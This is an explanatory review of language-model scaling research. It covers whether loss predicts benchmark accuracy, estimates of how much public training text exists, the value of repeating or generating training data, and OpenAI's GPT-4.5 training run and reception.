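From the small model to the medium one, the task loss falls but the answer changes from right to wrong. The two large models have the same task loss and the same rescaled probability for the correct option, but only version A answers correctly. A forecaster who knew the exact task loss therefore could not predict which of the two would be right. The answer is always right when the correct option has more than half of the rescaled probability, but below half it depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other options.

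The team tested five families of open models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks to see how much this matters. For each question, it calculated the correlation between score and training compute within each family. On ARC-Challenge, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log probability of the correct option. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to one across the listed options reduced that share to about 40%, and the share was lower still for accuracy. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

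These fluctuations need not cancel over a large test. Moving probability between wrong options changes the score on a question only if one of them is close to overtaking the correct option, so gains on some questions do not automatically balance losses on others. The Brier score did not help much either, since it uses the same rescaled probabilities. This limits the remedy that Schaeffer and colleagues proposed in 2023, because a smoother metric can remove an artificial jump and still be hard to predict.

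A better forecast would also have to predict the probabilities of the wrong options on each question. The team found some reason for optimism, because the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as models grow. But for a given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and nobody has yet shown that such a forecast would work. This problem arises only on tests with listed options. On HumanEval, where OpenAI made its advance forecast, a model writes its own answer, so the score doesn't depend on a list of wrong ones.

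### When models share their training data

If the trouble starts with the wrong options, the probability of the right answer should be easier to predict from general loss. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested this with more than 6,000 saved copies of models. They measured each model's loss on general text and its task loss on standard tests. In nearly every setting, one followed from the other by a power law with a floor on each side:

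task loss ≈ K × (general loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses the model could reach on the general text and on the task, and K and κ are fitted constants. The team then changed one part of the recipe at a time and retrained the models to see whether they stayed on the same curve.

Changing the training text moved the curve a long way. Model size, the length of text a model takes in at once, the learning rate and its schedule made no visible difference, and changing the tokenizer usually moved the curve only slightly. Most surprisingly, the architecture hardly mattered. Llama, a transformer, gave nearly the same curve as Mamba, a state-space model that reads text in order and keeps a running summary of it instead of comparing every token with the earlier ones.

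The table gives the results for models of about 420 million parameters after training on roughly 8 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of web pages selected for their educational value.

| Training text | Architecture | Average loss on general text | Average task loss | Task loss, MMLU | Task loss, HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 | 3.01 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.02 |
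| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 | 3.23 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 | 3.26 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 | 2.94 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 2.95 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and on C4 have the same average loss on general text, 3.58, but their task losses on MMLU are 2.24 and 5.33 respectively. On HellaSwag, which is about everyday situations, the C4 model is slightly ahead. The two models trained on the Pile have the lowest general loss in the table but are far from the best on the tasks. These figures fit Beren's argument that better-chosen text can give models abilities without an increase in scale.

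The match between architectures is good but not perfect. On FineWeb-Edu, Llama has the lower general loss, but Mamba's task loss is lower by 0.16. This difference is small compared with the gap of about 0.8 between FineWeb-Edu and the other two collections, but larger than some improvements researchers hope to detect. Even removing duplicates from the Pile shifted the curve a little.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues extend Du's result for models of three sizes to different architectures and training settings. Lourie and colleagues, in their 2026 study of small-scale experiments, call this match the "perplexity-capability correspondence" and rely on it. "Capability" here means task loss, so the correspondence doesn't cover the erratic step from task loss to accuracy. Mamba's accuracy on ARC-Challenge never rose above chance after training on FineWeb-Edu, but its task loss followed the curve as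 well there as on other tests.

The team's own models were also small and trained with standard methods. The paper mentions one exception from other researchers, who grew a model during training by adding layers to a shallower one. This changed how perplexity translated into accuracy. The match therefore seems to hold for ordinary training but may not hold for every method.

### Equal loss and different internals

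In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) kept the data fixed and looked for models with the same pretraining loss but different abilities. They needed to know the lowest possible loss exactly, so they used artificial text whose true probabilities they could calculate. The text came from a random grammar, a simple chain of hidden states, or an existing language model. Their models filled in missing words using the context on both sides, rather than predicting the next token.

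The team mostly used linear probes to test what the models had learned. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of a sentence, such as part of its grammatical structure, from the network's internal numbers. If the probe predicts the property well, the network represents that property in an easily usable form.

More training, larger models and a different training method each changed the results without changing the loss. Accuracy kept rising with more training after the loss had stopped falling. Larger models did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss, by 6.9% on the grammar text, 4.5% on the hidden-state text and 2.0% on the text from the language model. To change the method, the team trained one network with an extra objective designed to make it less useful without changing its predictions.

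| Model on the grammar text | Loss (minimum 3.196) | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to spoil the model | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

In the bottom row, the classifier gets the true probability of every possible word instead of input from a trained network. This row has the lowest possible loss but the worst results on both tasks. Perfect prediction is therefore not enough to make a sentence's structure easy to recover.

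Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to flatness. A network is at a flat minimum if small changes to its parameters barely raise the loss. Because training uses random batches of text, the parameters keep moving slightly even when the loss can fall no further. The team proves that, under certain assumptions, this movement carries them towards flatter regions. A large network can imitate any smaller one, so its flattest solution is at least as flat as the smaller network's. Flatter models did better in the experiments, but outside a very simple artificial language the team shows only a correlation.

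These results are evidence against treating loss as a complete measure of a model. They are weaker evidence about current systems, because the differences were clearest when loss was close to its minimum, and the researchers say that getting that close on real large-scale text is not yet computationally practical. Users of a modern language model also rarely train a classifier on its internals. But if frontier models do approach the minimum, their loss could stop falling while they continue to improve, and a laboratory that watched only the loss would stop training too early.

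### Forecasting from other scores

Losses from different training sets are hard to compare, so one solution is to leave loss out. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) built a scaling law from models others had already trained. They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight common tests, including MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K.

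The scores were highly redundant. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the few weighted sums of the scores that best capture the differences between models. One sum, roughly a general average, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Adding a second that emphasised reasoning and a third that emphasised programming brought the total to about 97%.

Within each family, the general measure rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute. The lines differed between families because some turn compute into ability more efficiently than others. The team then used an S-shaped curve to predict performance on a new test from the three measures. This allowed the team to fit one curve to dozens of models, whereas a single family usually has three to five.

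To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to 47 models with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOP) and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. The tasks included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, both on Wei's list of emergent abilities. For two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the compute limit by three quarters because too many of the weaker models were already nearly perfect. On all four tasks, the method predicted the rise in scores with a much lower mean squared error than a curve based on training compute, and it also did better than a curve based on model size.

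The team publicly fixed its formulas in May 2024 and promised to test them on later models. By September it had 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B, which used about 450 times as much compute as the largest model in the standard fit. The formulas' predictions held up on these models too. The method also predicted GPT-4's results on tests of agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, from the results of models that scored more than 10% lower.

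This record is impressive, but the task is easier than the one OpenAI faced with GPT-4, because the method needs the new model's scores on the eight standard tests, so the model must already exist. A laboratory could estimate those scores in advance from the trend in its own model family, but that would bring back the uncertainty of extrapolating from compute. The study does show that many apparently separate abilities rise together, and that some jumps looked unpredictable mainly because researchers had too few models to see the curve.

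Hu and colleagues trained a small neural network to forecast test scores using losses on individual pieces of text instead of their average. It learned from 144 runs, which covered six model sizes and 24 sets of training text. For each forecast, it receives the test scores so far and the probabilities that the language model gives to 256,000 pieces of text. Its forecasts were more accurate than those made with S-shaped curves.

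To find out what the loss contributed, the team trained two other versions, one on only the past test scores and one on the scores and the average probability. The table gives the mean error in points of accuracy.

| Test | S-shaped curve with the true loss | Scores only | Scores and average probability | Scores and individual probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 4.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
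| ARC-Easy | 5.0 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 4.7 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| MMLU | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| BoolQ | 6.5 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.3 |

On eight of the ten standard tests in the paper, including the first three in the table, adding the average loss made the forecast worse than using no loss information. The average may have made the network's forecasts worse because the evaluation included models with different training text and architectures, for which the same average means something else. The individual token probabilities helped on all ten tests. On the five tests in the table, most of the advantage over the S-shaped curve came from the early scores, and the token probabilities added less.

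The S-shaped curves had about four times their usual error on two unfamiliar model families, Pythia and OLMo-Hybrid. The network did better on these families. It also correctly predicted which of two competing training setups would be better 76.6% of the time, compared with about 64% for the curves. Its predictions can help in deciding which run to continue, although nearly one in four is wrong.

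### When loss is a good guide

Loss is usually a reliable way to compare two optimisers or two architectures trained on the same text, provided the tokenizer and held-out text are also the same. Small differences still need a direct test, as the gap between Llama and Mamba shows.

Loss on general text can't be used to rank models trained on different text. Task loss is a better guide because it is measured on the answers themselves. It can be used to predict average accuracy over many tests reasonably well when the largest small model is within a factor of about 20 or 30 of the target model's compute. Predicting accuracy on a single test also requires models that already score above chance, the same question format throughout, and some allowance for the probability that models give to the wrong options.

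Comparisons between one flagship model and the next rarely meet these conditions, because laboratories change their data as well as their scale. A large gain may therefore come from the data rather than from scale, and a benchmark score can disappoint even if the scaling law for loss still holds. Test scores that stay flat as models grow are also not enough to establish the limits claim, since a model can keep scoring at chance while the probability it gives to the right answers rises as predicted.

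## Training when text runs short

All of these forecasts assume that a developer can find as much text as the scaling law calls for. The input claim is that this will stop being true. Under the 2022 law, the best amount of text grows with the square root of compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, the amount of text D that suits a compute budget C is:

D = √(20C/6)

A hundred times the compute therefore needs ten times the text. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 1.8 trillion tokens, one of 10²⁶ needs 18 trillion, and one of 10²⁸ needs 183 trillion.

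### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the stock of public text written by people, and updated the estimate in 2024. They multiplied the number of pages in Google's index, about 250 billion, by 7,000 bytes of text per page and a quarter of a token per byte. These central values give about 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each value, their median estimate was 510 trillion.

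| Source | Median (trillion tokens) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Pages that search engines index | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |

Much of this text is too low in quality to be useful. The team judged from filtering experiments that developers could train on 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without making their models much worse. It then multiplied the result by three to five, because a model can learn from the same text more than once. This gives an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens, enough for a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is about 2,500 times Forethought's estimate of GPT-4's training compute.

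If training runs kept growing, the team expected one to use the whole stock of text between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median. Developers who train smaller models on extra text would use it up about a year sooner.

If a fifth of the indexed web is usable, it supplies only about 100 trillion different tokens, enough for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The forecast counts each token four times, which raises the compute the text can support sixteenfold, because that compute grows as the square of the number of tokens. The forecast therefore depends on whether a token is worth nearly as much the fourth time a model trains on it as the first.

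### Repeating the same text

An epoch is one pass over a dataset. Most developers of large language models had trained for a single epoch before *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) measured how much additional epochs help. The researchers trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on parts of C4. In one set of experiments, they kept model size and compute fixed and varied only how much of the text was repeated. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size that made one pass over 178 billion.

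By the 2022 formula, a single pass over the 44 billion tokens would have left the loss about 6% higher, so repetition gave roughly nine-tenths of the benefit of new text. To describe how this benefit fades, the team replaced the number of tokens in the 2022 formula with an effective number, D′:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. The table gives the formula's results for several numbers of passes.

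| Passes | Effective text, relative to one pass | Average value of a repeated token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 97% |
| 4 | 3.72 | 91% |
| 8 | 6.59 | 80% |
| 16 | 10.48 | 63% |
| 40 | 14.89 | 36% |

Text is never worth more than 16 times its own size in new text, however many passes a model makes over it. The team also discounted parameters beyond the number that suits a single pass. The fitted discount was steeper for extra parameters than for extra passes, so by the formula it is better to train a smaller model for more passes. A test with 25 billion different tokens supported this, where a model with 27% fewer parameters than the 2022 law gives reached a lower loss than one of the size given by that law.

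Getting the most out of a small dataset takes a great deal of compute. With 100 million tokens, the team cut the loss by more than half compared with a model trained in the usual single pass, but this took around 7,000 times the compute. Adding computer code also helped make up for scarce text. Mixing in Python doubled the effective number of tokens, even when the tests covered only ordinary language.

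In the 2023 formula, extra passes over the same text can stop helping but never make a model worse. Real models can overfit, which means they memorise their training text and get worse at predicting other text. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this but left it out of the formula because they expected suitable settings to prevent it.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that repeated text loses value sooner than the 2023 formula implies. They compared each repeated run directly with runs on new text, using models of 23 to 361 million parameters. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a new one, which agrees with the earlier work. But the average repeated token fell to half the value of a new one after four or five passes in models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. Under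 the 2023 formula, this should take about 25 passes. About a quarter of the repeated runs for which they had a comparison ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text.

They also found a simple rule for the cost of repetition, the extra loss compared with training on the same amount of new text:

extra loss = 0.0203 × z^1.07, where z = extra passes × parameters / different tokens

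The loss here is in bits per byte of text, which makes it less dependent on the tokenizer. By this rule, when a model with a billion parameters makes four passes over 20 billion tokens, the repetition adds 0.003 bits per byte to its loss. With four passes over only one billion tokens, it adds 0.066, about 25 times as much.

This matters for the input claim because the supply of web text is closer to fixed than to growing with the models. When the text is fixed, extra compute is best used to increase model size and passes over the text together, each roughly with the square root of compute. Every tenfold increase in compute then makes z, and with it the harm from repetition, more than ten times larger. At some point this harm outgrows the gain. For half a billion tokens, Chai and Xiong's fit puts that point at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes, beyond which more compute makes the model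 worse. In separate runs on a billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to 4 for one of 2 billion.

These experiments are too small to give exact limits for a frontier model. Llama 3 405B was trained on about 39 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, Chai and Xiong's fit puts the half-value point at six or seven passes, but Llama 3 405B is over a thousand times larger than any model in their main experiment. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) also offers a law for repeated text, but gives no constants for datasets like those used to train Llama or DeepSeek. Theory gives some reason to expect that larger datasets can be repeated more. Lyu (2026) finds this in an analysis of linear regression, and criticises the 2023 formula because its useful number of passes does not depend on the size of the dataset.

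### Spending more compute on the same text

The overfitting in these experiments depends partly on the training settings. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could get from a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute. They used 200 million tokens from the web. With ordinary settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the number of passes over the text for each size.

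Their first remedy was to increase weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each update and so makes memorising harder. The usual value is 0.1. The largest models did best with 3.2, about 30 times as much. The loss then fell steadily with size again, with N in billions of parameters:

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

By this fit, even an infinitely large model could not get below 3.43 on so little text. The next remedy was an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained models. Each model picks up somewhat different patterns from the same text. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each already got below the fit's limit for a single model.

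| Method | Lowest loss expected with unlimited compute | Text the ordinary method would need to match it | The same for the best models actually trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary settings, tuned passes and size | 3.75 | 1 times | 1 times |
| High weight decay, one model | 3.43 | 2.29 times | 2.09 times |
| High weight decay, ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17 times | 3.75 times |

The last column is safer to rely on, since the others extend curves fitted to four model sizes. Ensembles also take more compute to run, because every member has to process every request. The team avoided much of this extra compute through distillation, in which a smaller model learns from text that larger ones generate. A single 300-million-parameter model kept 83% of the improvement from an ensemble of eight.

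The gains appeared in test scores as well as in the loss. The team took Llama 3.2 3B, a small model that Meta had pretrained, and trained it further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, against 39.2% for a single model trained the standard way on the full 73 billion tokens. High weight decay did not help here, so the improvement came from smaller batches, repeated passes and the ensemble.

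These methods are fairly old, and most of the work was in finding the right settings. They still support a version of the recipe claim, because settings that work well when text is plentiful stop working when a larger model has to reuse the same text. A developer who kept those settings would see scaling fail. The settings have to change because text has become scarce relative to the model, and the same problem appears at 200 million tokens, far less text than frontier models train on.

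It is an open question whether the gains hold at the scale of the web. Kim and colleagues found similar improvements on datasets of up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fits suggest that the advantage stays constant at any size. But a web-scale dataset of 100 trillion tokens would be about 60,000 times larger than the largest they tested.

### Text written by models

Models can generate more text if people cannot write enough. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were already producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. Paying people to write on that scale would be impractical. The team calculates that 10 million people typing all day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, but their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

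A model's output is a distorted copy of what it learned and can lose information about the original text. If each new model trains on the last one's output, the results become more uniform and less realistic, which researchers call model collapse. Villalobos and colleagues also cite experiments in which repeated training on generated text brought diminishing gains or hurt performance, and others in which it made the scaling law itself worse. Keeping human text in the training mixture reduces the damage.

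Kim and colleagues got better results with this kind of mixture. They trained a model with 300 million parameters, let it generate text without any prompt, and trained a new model of the same size on that text together with the original 200 million tokens. The new model's loss was well below the first model's 3.57 and about equal to 3.43, the limit for infinitely large single models.

A model can learn from a copy of itself even though the generated text contains no facts that were not in the original. Kim and colleagues favour the explanation that the new model combines what its teacher learned with what it learns from its own random starting point, much like an ensemble of two. The generated text helped the model get more out of the same human text but did not replace that text, and the experiment does not show how many times in a row this could work.

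Generated text can help more when a program can check the answers. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, learned by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry learned geometry from synthetic problems. In such cases, the rules of the game or of logic provide information the model did not already have. Villalobos and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it was unclear whether this success would carry over to ordinary language, where checking is much harder.

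### Sutskever's argument

In December 2024, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Sutskever predicted that pretraining would end. He argued that compute keeps growing while the supply of text does not. He spoke of "peak data" and, according to Maginative's *Ilya Sutskever Signals the End of Current AI Training Methods*, compared text to a fossil fuel. He also used an analogy from evolutionary biology to suggest that the field might find another way to scale.

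The comparison with fuel is loose because, as The Decoder points out, data can be copied and oil can't. The Decoder suggests that he meant the knowledge in the text, which copying doesn't increase. The experiments with repeated text fit that reading fairly well, although a model learns only part of that knowledge in one pass.

Sutskever developed the argument a year later in an interview, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*. He said pretraining had attracted companies because they knew that putting more compute and data into a larger network would produce a better model, whereas money spent on research might produce nothing. Developers also did not have to decide what to teach the model, because they trained it on everything. But the data, he said, is "very clearly finite". When it runs out, a laboratory has to find a different recipe for pretraining, turn to reinforcement learning, or try something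 else.

He also doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do, although he agrees it would make a difference. His main reason is that models generalise far worse than people. A fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows much less, but understands it more deeply and avoids mistakes that models make. He compares models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, but has a less promising career than a student who practised for 100 hours and did very well.

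One objection is that evolution may have given people a head start. Sutskever accepts this for seeing and moving, but not for mathematics or programming, which are too recent for evolution to have shaped. He concludes that people learn in some better way, and that machines could too. He thinks researchers can look for it without the largest computers, since the first transformer experiments used at most 64 chips.

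The two parts of the argument are connected, because a shortage of text is a problem only for a learner that needs trillions of tokens. A method that learned as efficiently as a teenager would need far less text than already exists. But the argument about learning belongs to the limits claim and would hold even if text were unlimited. It is also hard to assess, because Sutskever says he has ideas about the missing principle but won't discuss them in public. His company depends on those ideas being right, just as the big laboratories depend on scaling.

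He conceded that Google's Gemini team appeared to have found a way to get more out of pretraining, though he was going by what people had posted on Twitter. Transformer opposes his view more firmly and reports little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. Villalobos and colleagues took a middle position. They expected relying on public human text alone to become unsustainable within a decade, but thought developers would probably find other sources first.

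### Overcome, postponed or not yet met

Published figures suggest that there has so far been enough general English text for the largest training runs. The largest datasets disclosed by 2024 held about 15 trillion tokens, while the indexed web has roughly 100 trillion usable ones. Frontier laboratories now rarely disclose their datasets, so a later model may have come much closer to using all of it. Laboratories also differ in which text they can access, and they may filter it more strictly than the estimate assumes.

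The date when text is expected to run out has also changed. Muennighoff and colleagues cite the first version of the stock estimate as predicting that high-quality English text would run out in 2024, while the revision gives a median date of 2028 for all public text. One likely reason is that researchers had shown in the meantime that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than collections of books and encyclopedias, which greatly enlarged the supply of good text. The 2028 date assumes that training runs keep growing. It will be later if laboratories use their compute for something other than larger pretraining runs, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

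Some fields are already short of training text. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists high-quality code, mathematical and medical text, and languages other than English. Many smaller languages have several orders of magnitude less text than a large model needs. Developers working in those languages already cope in part by repeating text and by adding code and text from other languages.

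Closed platforms and private messages hold perhaps two to three quadrillion more tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues estimate that using all of them would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half and would be a grave violation of privacy. They also judge the stocks of images and video too small to prevent the shortage. If the roughly fivefold gain in data efficiency that Kim and colleagues estimate held at full scale, the same amount of text would support about 27 times the compute under the square-root rule.

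Kim and colleagues estimate that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year and web text grows 3%. At those rates, the need for text doubles every year while the supply barely grows, so even a large one-time improvement would postpone the shortage by only a few years. Overcoming the shortage would require methods that each year get nearly twice as much out of the same text as the year before, or a source of new data that grows as fast as compute. Better use of data already accounts for part of the yearly progress in algorithms, but Villalobos and colleagues write that the exact share is unknown.

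## GPT-4.5 and the cost of one more step in scale

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released on 27 February 2025, is the best-documented attempt to take one more large step in pretraining. OpenAI disclosed little about the model, but three of its engineers discussed the training run with Sam Altman in a recorded conversation in April 2025. OpenAI's staff say that data first became a tighter limit than compute, for some purposes, with GPT-4.5.

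### How large the step was

GPT-4.5 probably used about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, though OpenAI has not published a figure. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), OpenAI's launch statement, links the model to a new "order of magnitude" of compute. Under the company's naming rule, a full version number stands for a hundredfold increase, so half a number stands for tenfold. Lockwood quotes chief system architect Amin Tootoonchian describing the project as "aiming for another 10x jump". Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* cites notes by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, that give the same factor.

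None of these statements is an independent measurement, and the factor may count more than arithmetic operations. Mark Chen has spoken of tenfold steps in compute and efficiency together. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, machine-generated notes on the conversation, gives the goal as a model ten times "smarter" than GPT-4, which can't be measured. If the factor counts only operations, and Forethought's estimate for GPT-4 is right, GPT-4.5 took about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

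Estimates of GPT-4.5's size loosely fit a tenfold increase in scale. According to Kahn, in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, outside experts put GPT-4 at up to 1.8 trillion parameters and GPT-4.5 at up to 4 or 5 trillion, which is 2.2 to 2.8 times as many. A tenfold increase split equally between parameters and text would give 3.2 times as many parameters.

### The reports about Orion

OpenAI's staff called GPT-4.5 Orion during development. In late 2024, anonymous employees told reporters that Orion had matched GPT-4 after a quarter of its training, but that the finished model improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, which summarises the reports, adds that training on synthetic data had made Orion too similar to earlier models. Employees of Google and Anthropic described similar disappointments with the next version of Gemini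 and Claude 3.5 Opus.

Orion would have found it hard to match the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4. By Forethought's figures, GPT-4 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-3, while Orion used perhaps ten times that of GPT-4. GPT-3 had also trained on too little text for its size, so GPT-4 could gain from a better balance between model size and training text as well as from scale.

The 2022 formula can be used to compare the two steps roughly. It gives a loss of 2.00 for GPT-3, 1.83 for GPT-4's estimated compute with the best split between model size and training data, and 1.79 for ten times that compute. The loss falls by 0.17 in the first step and 0.04 in the second. These are not estimates of the real losses, because DeepMind fitted the constants to its own text and GPT-4's actual split is unknown. But they show that a second gain about a quarter the size of the first would have been compatible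 with the scaling law.

Orion matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through training, which was also no cause for alarm. It had used about 2.5 times GPT-4's compute by then, but a model's loss stays somewhat high until the learning rate comes down.

Two former employees told Kahn that OpenAI had meant Orion to be GPT-5, but that it never showed the broad improvement that name would have implied. That may be true, but the name GPT-4.5 is weak evidence for it, because under OpenAI's naming rule a tenfold increase in scale raised the version number by only 0.5.

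### The launch and the scores

OpenAI called GPT-4.5 its "largest and best model for chat" and released it as a research preview. Altman warned that it "won't crush benchmarks" and, Sherwood News reported, called it "a giant, expensive model". The company was so short of chips that at first only subscribers to its $200-a-month plan could use the model in ChatGPT, though developers could pay for access from the first day. Chen nevertheless told Kantrowitz (2025), in *GPT 4.5 Is Now Live and Scaling Isn’t Dead*, that the model was proof that "we can continue the scaling paradigm".

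Earlier that month, Altman had announced that GPT-4.5 would be OpenAI's last model of its kind and that GPT-5 would have reasoning built in. Fortune (2025) called this an about-face on the strategy of ever-larger pretraining that OpenAI had followed since 2018. The technical paper released with GPT-4.5 stated that the model was "not a frontier model", but according to Kahn, OpenAI deleted that line within hours.

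The table gives OpenAI's own percentage scores for GPT-4.5, GPT-4o (its everyday model), and o3-mini (a small reasoning model trained to work through a problem in text before answering).

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| MMMLU (exam questions in many languages) | 81.5 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
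| MMMU (questions with images) | 69.1 | 74.4 | not given |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 23.3 | 32.6 | 10.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test. It gave 38% fewer wrong answers on GPQA, but only about 11% fewer on SWE-bench Verified. Human testers preferred its answers to GPT-4o's in 57% to 63% of comparisons. The much smaller o3-mini did far better than GPT-4.5 in competition mathematics and software repair, but worse on freelance jobs and slightly worse on multilingual questions.

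These scores do not isolate the effect of scale. GPT-4o was a later model than GPT-4, with its own improvements, and GPT-4.5 differed from both in more than size. In its launch statement, OpenAI credits "architecture and optimization innovations" alongside more compute and data. It had also developed ways to train large models on data from smaller ones, and OpenAI (2025) mentions new supervision techniques in the model's system card. Yet in the launch statement, OpenAI also attributes the benchmark gains to "purely scaling up unsupervised learning".

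Reactions were mixed. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field's methods, called the model "a nothing burger", and Karpathy found the improvement limited for ten times the compute. Early users reported that it lagged behind reasoning models in mathematics, coding and logic. But OpenAI's team said in April that people had liked it much more than the company expected.

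### Failed law, high price or better rivals

If the scaling law had failed, GPT-4.5's loss would have ended above the forecast. OpenAI gave no loss figure at launch, and its engineers did not compare a forecast with a result in the conversation, but they spoke as though the law had held. In Lockwood's transcript, one of them attributes the model's common sense and grasp of nuance to a "few extra bits" of test loss. *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training* (2025), another machine-made summary, reports the researcher Daniel Selsam as saying that scaling held up well for GPT-4.5. This evidence is second-hand and comes from people with a stake in the answer.

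In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow compared GPT-4.5's benchmark scores with a trend fitted to the scores and compute of eight text-only Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released the eight models within eight months, so most of the difference between them should come from scale. When tmychow extended the trend tenfold from GPT-4, GPT-4.5 fell on or above the line.

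This makes a collapse of the law unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a smaller shortfall. The Llama trend holds the recipe nearly constant, whereas GPT-4.5 came two years after GPT-4 and had a better recipe. That improvement should have put GPT-4.5 above the line, so if it only landed on the line, it may have gained less from scale than the trend implies.

The model's price is a simpler explanation for the disappointment. Lockwood lists $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 and 10 times the prices of the GPT-4o version used in ChatGPT. Kahn puts the difference at 15 to 30 times. The model was also slow. Willison waited 112 seconds for it to write the code for one drawing. OpenAI said at launch that it had not decided whether to keep selling access to developers in the long term.

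Lockwood considers GPT-4.5 "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws", because the release met with indifference and Altman soon stopped speaking of superintelligence as imminent. He also thinks the model was not good enough to justify the cost of running it. None of this shows that the model's loss differed from the forecast, but his judgment about cost supports the claim about returns, at least for a chat model sold in early 2025.

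Customers could also choose models that had improved in another way. In *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (Axios, 2025), Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief, said that o1, the company's first reasoning model, was better than GPT-4.5 on most problems. He concluded that pretraining was not the best use of compute at the time. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed that OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model, and had seen this as a disaster.

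Such comparisons are between a large model without reasoning training and either smaller models with it or a rival's model built with different data and methods. To measure how much the tenfold increase in scale helped, OpenAI would have had to give the same reasoning training to a model of GPT-4.5's size and to a smaller one. It predicted that models like GPT-4.5 would be a stronger foundation for reasoning, but published no such test at launch.

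### What broke during training

The April conversation is the best public evidence on the recipe claim, because the engineers described what they had to change. They began work about two years before the release, knowing that a large new chip cluster was coming, and planned for about a year before starting the run. They did several large trial runs and checked whether each proposed improvement kept its benefit as models grew. The project took hundreds of people and, by one engineer's account, almost all of OpenAI's effort.

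Much of the redesign was to the computing system. No single cluster had enough chips, so the team had to spread the run over several. The team also changed how the system managed the state of training. The machine-learning and systems teams worked together for six to nine months before the run to fit the model's architecture to the hardware.

The team still started the run with unresolved problems. Failures were frequent at first because the hardware was new, and became much rarer as the team learned its faults. At one point the estimated time to finish was two years, but it fell to a manageable length as the engineers fixed the main problems.

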